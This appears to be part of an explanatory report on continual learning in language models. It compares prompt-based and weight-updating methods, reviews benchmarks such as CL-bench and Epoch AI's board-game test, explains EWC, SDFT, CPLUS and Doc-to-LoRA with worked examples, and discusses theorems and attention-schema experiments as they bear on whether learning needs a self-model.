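Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on one small language model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The model went through a series of stages, and each method could make its usual kind of change between stages. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on all the stages.

| Family | Methods | What carries over to the next stage |
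|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | GEPA, ACE | A revised prompt or list of advice |
| Supervised learning | SFT, SDFT | Changed weights |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | Changed weights |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained add-on, or weight changes that reset after each input |

As well as backward transfer, they measured forward transfer, which is how much earlier learning helps with a task the model hasn't studied yet:

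FWT = (1/(T−1)) × sum over i from 2 to T of (R(i−1,i) − R(0,i))

R(0,i) is the score on task i before any training. In the invented office table, the assistant scored 0.30 on scheduling after studying only invoices, and 0.25 on expense claims after studying scheduling. If it had scored 0.25 and 0.20 on these two tasks before any training, forward transfer would be (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05.

In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated skills in order: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions, with 500 examples for each. GEPA, which rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, improved the finance results by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. ACE, which edits a list of advice, showed the same pattern but lost less. SDFT, which trains the weights while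 pulling the model's answers towards those of its earlier version, was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three skills.

Some of this forgetting may be due to answer formats. Each skill required its own format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt revised for biology could ruin the finance scores even if the model could still do the sums. The experiment carried a single prompt or list forward, but an office could keep a separate prompt for each kind of work.

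The next experiment tested a pattern too weak to see in a few examples. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It started at about 50%, no better than guessing. GEPA and ACE did worse on later years than on the years they had learned from, and GEPA's prompt filled up with generic advice about financial analysis. GRPO, which tries several answers and reinforces the better ones, also did badly because so many of its rewards depended on luck. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones. With only 50 test reports per year, though, 62% on a single year would mean 31 correct answers instead of 25, and guessing would get at least that many right about 6% of the time.

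Harrington and colleagues also gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and tested whether it retained facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, because it wrote new facts into the prompt. It also had the advantage of checking its prompts against a validation set of changed facts as it worked. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, while SDFT's fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

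These losses may come largely from messy data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When Harrington and colleagues filtered out cosmetic edits and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO, which learns from better and worse versions of the model's own answers, both scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, and SDPO had scored 0.17 before training. The cleaner test therefore gives little reason to think that updating a fact must damage related facts, but most of the methods also learned little in it.

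Prompt-based learning did better in the last experiment, which used a simulated Gmail account. Each task depended on what the model had done before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. ACE's list of advice raised the share of three-step tasks that the larger model, Qwen-32B, completed from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its score from zero to 40%. We can't tell from these results which approach is better, because the models differ in size and only one had a stronger agent to copy. Both approaches scored near zero on ten-step tasks.

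Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods fit each new stage quickly but degrade on future tasks, and that most kinds of change need some learning in the weights. The first conclusion holds for unrelated skills and the financial reports, but much less for the Gmail tasks. The second is harder to extend beyond the model they tested, because good notes require a model that can write and use them. They acknowledge that larger models, or models using their reasoning mode, might behave differently.

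### Learning new material from a document

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a small version of Byrnes's textbook experiment. It tested whether models could use material that wasn't in their training data. Experts invented a legal system for a fictional country, designed a programming language, altered scientific definitions and gathered obscure manuals. They produced 500 sets of material, spending an average of about 20 hours on each, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. The input averages 10,400 tokens and contains everything needed for the answer.

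At launch, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and ten leading models averaged 17.2%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%. Models therefore learn something from a new text, but usually not enough to complete the task.

Each task has a checklist of 16.6 items on average, and an answer must pass every item to count as solved. If a model passed each item independently 92% of the time, it would solve about 0.92^16.6 = 25% of the tasks. Real items aren't independent, but a model that scores 23.7% can still be giving mostly correct answers. Whether that is good enough depends on the work, since a summary with a small error is often still useful, but a payment with one may go to the wrong client.

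Models did worst when they had to find a rule themselves, by inferring laws from data or working inside a simulated environment. They averaged 11.8% on these tasks, about six points lower than on tasks where the material stated the rules. All the models also did worse as the input grew longer. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the material, 61.5% misapplied something, and many did both. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

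The checklists seem to demand only things the models could have known. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use a context and found only limited gains over supplying the full text. ContextGuard has since done better with a small model, raising the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 10.43% to 15.8% in May 2026, according to Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*.

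Later results for large models are scarce. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* lists only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, a score that its developer reported and nobody had verified as of June 2026. The launch scores describe models from around the end of 2025, so they may underestimate the best current models. A related benchmark with images, *CLBench-V*, reports a best overall score of 0.2847 among six models.

None of this settles Byrnes's thought experiment. His textbook describes a field wildly unlike anything in the training data, whereas a fictional country's laws still work much like real ones. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new but the model already has the reasoning ability. Still, low scores on this easier test make it hard to assume that current models could master Byrnes's textbook.

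### Improving with practice

Some tests measure whether models improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a little-known, mostly card-based board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours per session. A model plays ten games, the first eight for learning, and its score is the better result from the last two, out of 21 objectives. When the model's context reaches about 250,000 tokens, the system replaces the text with a summary, so the model depends on summaries and its own notes to remember earlier games.

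To separate learning from general ability, Epoch AI also ran models for only two games and told them to score as high as possible immediately. In July 2026, models did not do detectably better with ten games than with two, and some did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. The models' weights did not change between games, and the gains support the claim in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that weak note-taking held earlier models back.

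Note-taking remains a weak point. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Longer runs of 18 games added little, and Epoch AI dropped them in September. The levelling off could reflect a limit on learning from notes, or just poor note-taking by the models in those runs.

Keeping the full record can work better than summarising it, at least while the record fits in the context. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests systems on six series of related jobs, such as fixing problems in one codebase or playing poker against an opponent with predictable habits. It measures gain, which is the difference in performance between a system that carries its experience forward and the same system reset before each job. The results below are for four systems that all use GPT-5.4.

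| What carries over | Overall score | Gain from experience | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Mem0, an external memory | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| In-context learning with a notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| ACE's list of advice | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |

Plain in-context learning had the best overall score, but Mem0 gained more from experience. ACE cost more than three times as much as either and gained least, so its success on the simulated Gmail tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of work. All twelve systems in the benchmark gained something from experience. None of the four in the table updates its weights, so the results don't show whether training on the same jobs would have helped more.

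### When context is enough

Context works best for things people can state briefly, such as facts, preferences and procedures. If the office assistant needs to know which account a client uses, a short note will do, provided the assistant finds and follows it. The evidence that context works is weaker for patterns spread across hundreds of cases. Models did worse on CL-bench when they had to infer the rule, and the prompt-based methods failed to find a lasting signal in the financial reports. But most of the methods that changed the weights didn't find one either, so a failure of context doesn't show that changing the weights would have worked.

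The length of time matters too, and no experiment here covers a year of work. Snorkel AI's longest series has 120 jobs, and Epoch AI's usual test has ten games. The Wikipedia experiment spans about ten weeks of changes to the world, but the model received them in three batches. By the storage arithmetic, memories would fill the context window in 50 to 500 days. But the model may not use a note that fits, since every model on CL-bench did worse with longer inputs.

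Writing a note costs little, but the operator pays each time the model reads it. At the $0.60 per million input tokens that LLM Stats lists for MiniMax M3, reading 500,000 tokens of memories once for each of ten daily tasks would cost $3 a day. Rereading them all at 100 steps in every task would cost $300 a day, although saving the intermediate numbers for reuse would reduce this. Changing the weights costs more at the start. In Harrington and colleagues' experiments, each training stage used 500 examples and took up to an hour on eight H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, but the model doesn't need to read those examples again afterwards.

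These trade-offs favour notes for details that change often or rarely come up, and training for stable skills that the assistant uses thousands of times. They also give the weights view some support as a practical claim, since a system may benefit from changing its weights even where notes would be enough. Byrnes's stronger claim, that a frozen model can't build years of new expertise at all, is still untested, because nobody has run one for long enough in a new enough field.

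## How models learn by changing their weights, and what this provably requires

A change to a model's weights, unlike a note, affects everything the model does afterwards, so training an assistant in a new skill can damage its old ones. Researchers have several ways to limit this damage, and some have proved what a solution would require. If continual learning needs a self-model, one should appear somewhere in these methods or proofs.

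### Why ordinary training forgets

Suppose a network has only two weights. It learned invoices first, and both weights ended at 0, the best value for that task. The office now trains it on expense claims. Each weight θ adds ½(θ − 1)² to the error on expense claims, so the best value for both weights is now 1. At each step, gradient descent moves each weight by the step size times (1 − θ). With a step size of 0.5, both weights go from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and end up close to 1.

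The error on invoices depends much more on the first weight than on the second. Suppose the first weight adds ½ × 10 × θ² to that error and the second adds ½ × 0.1 × θ², where θ is the value of the weight in question. When both weights reach 1, the error on invoices has risen from 0 to 5.05, and the first weight accounts for 5 of that. The update rule uses only the error on expense claims, so the rising error on invoices does not limit how far the first weight moves.

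### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 to deal with this. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum over i of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after training on the old task, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and a larger F_i makes the spring stiffer.

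To estimate F, the training program runs the network on the old task. For each weight, it measures how fast the log-probability of an answer changes as the weight changes, squares that rate, and averages the squares over many examples. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

In the two-weight example, let λ = 1, with F = 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Each weight settles where the two gradients sum to zero, at (θ − 1) + Fθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + F).

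| Result after training on expense claims | Plain gradient descent | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| First weight (F = 10) | 1 | 0.09 |
| Second weight (F = 0.1) | 1 | 0.91 |
| Error on invoices | 5.05 | 0.08 |
| Error on expense claims (1 before training) | 0 | 0.42 |

EWC barely changes the first weight, so most of the new learning comes from changes to the second. The network keeps nearly all its skill with invoices but only partly learns expense claims, which is an example of the stability-plasticity trade-off.

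EWC stores one importance value per weight, so it doesn't account for how changes to different weights combine. Suppose performance on invoices depended only on the sum of the two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would then leave performance unchanged, but EWC would penalise both changes.

F is a borderline case of a self-model. It describes the system's own weights and controls how they change, but the network never takes F as input. A separate training program computes and applies it, and deleting it would not change the trained network's answers. F also contains nothing about what the network is processing now or will process next, so it is more accurate to call it a record of which weights matter. If F still counts as a self-model, the claim that learning needs a self-model would imply very little about consciousness or attention.

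### Learning from a better-informed copy

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model's in-context learning to decide how its weights should change. Their method is SDFT, the one that kept all three unrelated skills in Harrington and colleagues' comparison. It works as follows:

1. The training program takes a question and an expert's answer to it. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads both. Another copy, the student, reads only the question.
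2. The student writes its own answer.
3. At each token of that answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. It changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With x for the question and c for the expert's answer, the loss is:

loss = KL( student(· | x) ‖ teacher(· | x, c) )

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the student gives account 31 a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the update raises the student's probability. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

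The student trains on its own answers, so the corrections address mistakes it actually makes. This seems to matter, because a student trained on the same teacher's answers did worse. On tool-use questions, a 7-billion-weight model got 42% right without the expert's answer and 100% with it. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained directly on the experts' answers did. Its probabilities were only about half as far from the original's.

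Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones with SDFT, but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. They also taught a model about 2025 natural disasters, which its original training data didn't cover.

| Method | Every detail correct | Questions that use the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
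| Training on the raw articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The frozen model did slightly better than SDFT, but it always received the right article, which an office search tool couldn't guarantee. Training on raw text did so badly that a model trained this way on the year's emails would probably learn little.

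SDFT also depends on in-context learning, the ability it is supposed to replace. A 3-billion-weight model was too weak at this to be a useful teacher and did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better with SDFT. SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, struggled to teach step-by-step reasoning to models that didn't already do it, and did not eliminate forgetting. A follow-up paper, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution and calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice".

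SDFT gets its information about the system from the student's own answers and from how an expert's answer changes the model's probabilities. Neither copy contains an added model of what it is attending to, so SDFT has no attention schema.

### Checking updates against past behaviour

An office that downloads an open model gets the weights but not the training data, so it has little material for checking whether old skills survive. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, have the model produce this material itself. Their method, CPLUS, works like this:

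1. The office collects a few questions that the model already answers correctly, perhaps only four or eight.
2. Before training starts, a frozen copy of the model reads some of them, writes new questions of the same kind and answers those too. Cho and colleagues call the results self-probes and normally use 512 of them.
3. At the start of each pass through the new data, the training program works out how the error on the collected questions and on the self-probes would change with each weight, and averages the two gradients.
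4. For each weight, it multiplies this average gradient by the change that the new data calls for. A positive product means that the change would probably raise the old error, so the program marks it as harmful.
5. The program averages these decisions over recent steps and scales each change accordingly, so a weight can receive part of an update.

Suppose the average gradient for one weight is 2, so raising the weight would raise the old error. Multiplying this gradient by a proposed change of +0.01 gives +0.02, so the change counts as harmful. A change of −0.01 gives −0.02 and can go ahead. EWC would penalise a move away from the old value in either direction, but CPLUS restrains only the harmful one.

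The self-probes record the model's own answers, so some may be wrong. The model never trains on them, so a wrong answer can slow down a useful change but can't directly teach the model an error. In matched tests, the model kept more of its old answers when the probes were used this way than when it trained on them.

Cho and colleagues tested CPLUS on five models with up to about 4 billion weights. It preserved more of the previously correct answers than the main alternatives in 118 of 120 settings. After four sets of multiple-choice questions in sequence, average accuracy was 78.87%, compared with 69.73% for replay of stored examples, the best alternative.

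One test, run once on the smallest model, shows how much the self-probes contribute. The model kept 55% of its correct answers when only the eight collected questions guided the updates, 71% with only the self-probes, and 80% with the full method.

CPLUS makes more use of information about the system than the other methods here, because the model generates a sample of its own behaviour and the training program checks each update against it. But the sample contains only ordinary questions and answers, and nothing about how the model arrived at them. Cho and colleagues also show that, without the smoothing in the last step, one small update harms old skills by at most the error in the estimated gradient times the size of the update. The important thing is therefore a good estimate of how the update will affect old behaviour, and a large store of real examples could supply one without any self-probes.

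### Changing prompts and weights together

Some of what an assistant learns doesn't belong in the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) train a model's weights while also rewriting its prompts, so that the prompts can hold task-specific details. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that there is no good reason to restrict learning to either the context or the weights.

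Each cycle of their fast-slow training starts with GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method from Harrington and colleagues' comparison. The current model attempts some training questions, and a separate frozen language model reads the attempts, including the errors, and suggests better prompts. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different questions. The training program then updates the weights six times by reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times under each prompt, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. The next cycle rewrites the prompts for the changed model.

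Tiwari and colleagues compared fast-slow training with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. Fast-slow training needed 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps to match the best score from reinforcement learning. At the same score, the fast-slow model's output probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's.

Fast-slow training also preserved plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. After training on mathematics, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone couldn't learn to check factual claims. Its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The fast-slow model learned that task about as well as a model that had never trained on mathematics. In another test, a single training run switched from fact-checking to predicting the output of code, then to physics. During the code stage, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 18.5%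 to at most 21.1%, while fast-slow training reached 39.8%.

How much the new prompts and the new weights each contributed depended on the task. On a hard fact-checking test, the new prompts alone gave 10.6%, the new weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all the improvement came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. This supports the weights view for some skills, at least as a practical claim.

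In fast-slow training, the information about the system is a record of its attempts, errors and scores. This is self-monitoring, and a separate language model does part of it. No component tracks or predicts the model's attention.

### Turning a document into a weight change

The methods so far need many training steps. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a second network to produce the weight change for a document directly. A LoRA adapter, named after low-rank adaptation, is a pair of thin matrices, A and B, that modify a larger weight matrix W:

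new W = W + α × B × A

The number α sets the size of the change. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, but an adapter of rank 8 has only 8 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 8 = 16,000. The original weights don't change, so removing the adapter restores the old model.

To make an adapter, the system runs the document through the frozen language model once. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, takes the activations from each layer and produces A and B. The system then attaches the adapter and removes the document from the context window. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on many documents so that the adapted model's answers without the document would match the original model's answers with it.

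On a reading test, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the original model's score with the text in context. On a test with longer documents, making an adapter took about 0.2 seconds and gave 86% of the full-context score. Training an adapter for each document by gradient descent took 40 seconds and gave 90%, but the training used the actual test question. Training on 25 generated questions instead took almost eight minutes and gave 75%.

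Later work confirms that the approach is promising but still loses information. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better results than earlier adapter generators, though a model given the full text still does better. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to a model with 284 billion weights. After converting an unseen document into an adapter, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. Reproducing a document is easier than using it to do a task, and tests on real tasks are still to come.

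Having an adapter for one document isn't enough for continual learning, because a year of office work would produce thousands of adapters, and someone would have to choose between them or combine them. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes a learned way to merge them within a limited size.

Doc-to-LoRA uses the most direct information about a system's internal state, since the hypernetwork reads the model's own activations. But the activations can also come from a different model. In one experiment, the hypernetwork read those of a model that could process images. The adapter it produced let a text-only model sort pictures into ten categories with 75% accuracy, although the hypernetwork had trained only on text. If another model's activations work, the method doesn't depend on access to a self. The activations represent the content of the document or picture, and no part of the system predicts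 where attention will go next.

### What deployed systems do

These are all research methods. As of late 2026, no widely deployed frontier model is publicly known to update its weights from use, so the evidence on continual weight updates comes from experiments that last hours or days. Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026 and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* in October 2026 both described current systems as having fixed weights. Neither paper surveyed every product, and a developer could be experimenting without announcing it.

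### Why a perfect learner needs a perfect memory

The methods above work to some extent without an attention schema. A much better learner might still need one, and only a theorem could settle that for every possible method.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, prove one of the most general results. Their continual learner carries its current weights and any other stored information from task to task. The other information is F in EWC and a set of old examples in replay. After each task, an optimal learner must meet a chosen standard, such as an average error below 5%, on that task and every earlier one.

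Suppose the learner has a single weight. It handles invoices well enough with any value between 0 and 4, and expense claims with any value between 3 and 8. Only values from 3 to 4 work for both. If the learner remembers that its weight is 1 but not that the limit for invoices is 4, it can't tell that 3.5 would still work for invoices and 5 wouldn't. After learning both tasks, it has to remember the whole range from 3 to 4, because a third task might work only between 3.8 and 6.

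Perfect memory here means storing enough to identify the weight settings that still work for every earlier task, which may not require keeping every old example. With millions of weights, the set of such settings can be very complicated. Knoblauch and colleagues show that finding a setting that works for all the tasks is generally NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

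The proof makes no assumption about how the tasks are related, and it requires the learner to succeed on every possible sequence of them. In practice, office tasks resemble each other, and an assistant that sometimes forgets an old rule can still be very useful. People also learn for decades despite poor memories. The theorem rules out an efficient method that is guaranteed to succeed in every case, but it still allows good continual learning.

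Peng, Chen and Papadimitriou prove a related but more concrete limit in *Memory bounds for continual learning*. The memory a continual learner needs grows, again in the worst case, in proportion to the number of tasks. A system of fixed size that has to keep learning forever may therefore run out of memory, whether it stores what it learns in weights or in text.

Neither result requires a self-model. The learner in Knoblauch's theorem must remember which of its possible weights still work, but it can do this by storing all its old examples and testing any weights on them. Knoblauch concludes in slides on the theorem that, in practice, methods that memorise past data should do better than penalties such as EWC. However, CPLUS beat plain replay when only a few examples were available.

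### Recognising the task

An assistant must also work out which of its skills a new document calls for. In class-incremental learning, a system learns groups of categories one after another and must then choose among all of them without being told which group an input belongs to. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split this into two problems:

P(account 31 | document) = P(account 31 | document, invoice) × P(invoice | document)

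If the assistant gives a probability of 0.70 to the document being an invoice, and 0.95 to the right account once it knows the document is an invoice, the overall probability is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Kim and colleagues prove that a system does well overall if and only if it does well both at recognising the task and at predicting within it. They also connect task recognition to out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike the training data. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) shows that performance on each bounds performance on the other.

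The theorem covers classification when nobody supplies the task label. If the office had separate inboxes for invoices and expense claims, the second factor would be 1 and the assistant would only need to choose the account. The theorem doesn't show that task recognition is always possible. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning can succeed, assuming that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs.

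*Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises tasks in this way. The system keeps a language model frozen and adds separate groups of small trainable modules for mathematics, science and code. Each group has an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal features for prompts on that subject. For each new prompt, the system uses the group whose autoencoder reconstructs the prompt's features with the least error. If every group's error is too large, it uses the original model alone. After it was trained on all three subjects, the system's average accuracy was 10.40% higher than the original model's.

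This is a simple kind of self-monitoring, because the system records which inputs its added modules can handle, so Kim's theorem comes closer than Knoblauch's to requiring information about the learner itself. But the autoencoders only measure how familiar an input is. They don't represent the model's attention or predict how it will change, and a system can meet the theorem's conditions without doing either.

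### Regulators and world models

Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If learning involves controlling one's own attention or weights, their claim appears to imply that a good learner must model itself.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than that slogan. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they prove that the simplest such regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold and the cooling when it is hot. They count this fixed link from states to actions as a model of the room, even though the thermostat can't predict tomorrow's temperature or represent where the window is.

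Conant and Ashby's theorem implies a self-model only if the regulated system is part of the learner. Graziano uses a control argument of this kind for attention. The training program could also be treated as the regulator and the network's weights as the system. The program then has a model in Conant and Ashby's sense if it always responds to the same weights and data with the same update. Plain gradient descent can meet this condition and still forget, so having such a model doesn't guarantee continual learning. This kind of model is also very different from the simplified, predictive description in an attention schema.

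*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a stronger idea of a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably achieve many different goals, each of which may take several steps, its choices alone are enough to work out approximately how the environment responds to each action. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more reliable and can handle longer sequences of goals. The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate, one-step goals.

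Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change. Continual learning is mostly about changing conditions, so the theorem describes a competent agent between changes better than one that is still learning after a change. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent consults a separate model.

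Part of an agent can count as part of its environment. If a delivery robot has to plan its trips around its battery, a model of how its actions affect the world would include how they drain the battery. By the same reasoning, an agent would need a model of its own attention if it had to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals about the state of that attention. An assistant that files invoices has no such goals, and a further argument would be needed to show that learning to file them over a year creates any.

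## What an attention schema does in a neural network

According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, a system controls its attention better if it contains a simplified description of that attention. If so, a self-model would help even an agent with no goals about its own attention. An assistant that files invoices, for example, still has to attend to the right part of each invoice. Several groups have tested the theory by building such descriptions into small neural networks, but mostly on one task at a time.

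### Why controlling attention might take a model

According to Graziano and Webb, signals in the brain compete for attention, and the winning signal is processed more deeply and so has more influence over what a person does and remembers. An outside event such as a ringing phone can determine which signal wins, but so can the person, as when a bookkeeper chooses to concentrate on a column of figures. The attention schema is supposed to help with this internal control.

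The theory compares the schema with the brain's model of the body, which predicts as well as describes. In *Consciousness and the attention schema* (2020), Graziano explains that the model of an arm includes how a command will move it. The model is separate from the arm, since it can outlast an amputation and produce a phantom limb. An attention schema would describe how wide and intense attention is, how fast it moves, whether a distractor is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and decisions. It wouldn't describe the object of attention. When the bookkeeper reads an invoice, one model in her brain represents the invoice, and the schema represents her attention as narrow, strong and starting to drift.

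The argument for having a schema comes from engineering, where a controller generally works better with a model of whatever it controls. (Graziano cites Conant and Ashby's theorem here, but the theorem implies much less.) Suppose a spotlight of attention, three columns wide, has to follow a falling ball down a noisy screen. One trip round the control loop goes like this:

1. The current state of attention is a spotlight centred on column 6, covering columns 5 to 7. The ball was moving right but has begun to fall straight down column 5, at the spotlight's edge. The schema records where the spotlight is.
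2. The controller uses this position to predict the effect of each possible move. Another step to the right would put the spotlight over columns 6 to 8 and lose the ball.
3. The controller corrects its course by moving the spotlight one column to the left.
4. In the new state, the spotlight covers columns 4 to 6, with the ball in the middle. The schema updates to match, and the loop starts again.

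A controller without a schema would have to work out the spotlight's position from the screen, so a schema should help more when that is harder to do. In a 2017 article for engineers, Graziano writes that he doesn't know whether a schema would help artificial intelligence, because computers can process more information than brains, and faster, and engineers might find a better solution.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining how a model of attention helps with control doesn't yet explain why people claim to be aware of things. A network could control its attention better with a schema even if Graziano is wrong about consciousness.

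### An agent with a ready-made schema

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, turned the falling ball into a game on a 10-by-10 grid of pixels. The ball is a single black pixel that starts in a random column and takes ten steps to reach the bottom, first diagonally and then straight down. Outside a 3-by-3 spotlight, each pixel except the ball has a 50% chance of being black at each step, so the ball is hard to find. Inside the spotlight there is no noise. The agent moves the spotlight and a paddle at the bottom of the grid. At each step, it gains half a point if the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point if it isn't. It gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

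The agent was a network with three layers of 200 units. It learned by deep Q-learning, which uses trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will bring. It also had a memory of every earlier step in the current game. Its schema was a second 10-by-10 grid that always showed the spotlight's position and contained nothing about the ball.

Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents, each from different random weights, on 150,000 games. With the schema, the agents kept the ball in the spotlight on about 8.5 out of 10 steps, for a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5, and caught about 70% of the balls. Agents trained without the schema kept the ball in the spotlight on only about 5.4 out of 10 steps, for a tracking score of about 0.4.

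Performance also fell sharply when the researchers trained agents with the schema and then blanked it out, but this shows only that those agents had come to rely on the extra grid. The agents trained without a schema are better evidence because they had the chance to learn another method.

In principle, a network without a schema could have located the spotlight from the screen, where it appears as a patch with at most one black pixel. But a 3-by-3 patch of pure noise also has at most one black pixel about 2% of the time, and the grid contains 64 possible patches, so a single frame will often contain another patch that looks like the spotlight. Wilterson and Graziano accept that more training or a larger network might have closed the gap. Their result supports the claim that a schema makes it much easier for a small network to control attention, but not that control is impossible without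 one.

The schema was also always correct, and the agent didn't have to build it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) treats the experiment as support for the theory's claim about control rather than as a test of subjective experience. Even on control, it leaves open whether a system would develop a schema of its own.

### An agent that makes its own schema

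In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) replaced the ready-made grid with one that the agent could use as a schema if that helped. The new grid contained a black square that the agent could move separately from the spotlight. The square began each game at the spotlight's position, but the agent got no reward for keeping it there.

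Their agent chose its actions with a four-layer network of 1,000 units per layer and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another trial-and-error method. Unlike Wilterson and Graziano's agent, it had no memory of earlier frames. These are its average scores with 50% noise.

| Condition | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square freely | 3.74 | 1.73 |
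| Square always matches the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random during testing | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square during testing | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square during training or testing | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The free square worked as well as a perfect copy of the spotlight's position, although it didn't follow the spotlight exactly. To find out what information the square held, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. This network was right 60% of the time from the screen alone and 81% of the time when it also saw the square, so the square held useful but incomplete information about the spotlight's position.

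The harm to performance from making the square move at random depended strongly on the amount of noise, and was greatest at 50%. The ball is visible everywhere when there is no noise. With 100% noise, everything outside the spotlight is black, so the spotlight stands out clearly. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each noise level, but the pattern fits their explanation that a schema helps when attention matters and its state is hard to infer from the input.

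The researchers add that a larger network or a memory of earlier frames might reduce the need for a schema. The square let the agent carry information from one step to the next, so some of the benefit may have come from remembering rather than from modelling attention. The researchers also chose the schema's shape, starting position and three possible moves, so the network didn't develop it entirely on its own.

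An office assistant built on a language model usually has a record in its context window of the files it has opened and the searches it has run. This record makes its recent focus easy to see, at least at the level of whole documents, so on Piefke's explanation a separate attention schema would add little there. One could also call the record a crude attention schema, in which case many assistants already have one. But the context window contains no record of the attention scores inside the model.

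### Schemas in teams of agents

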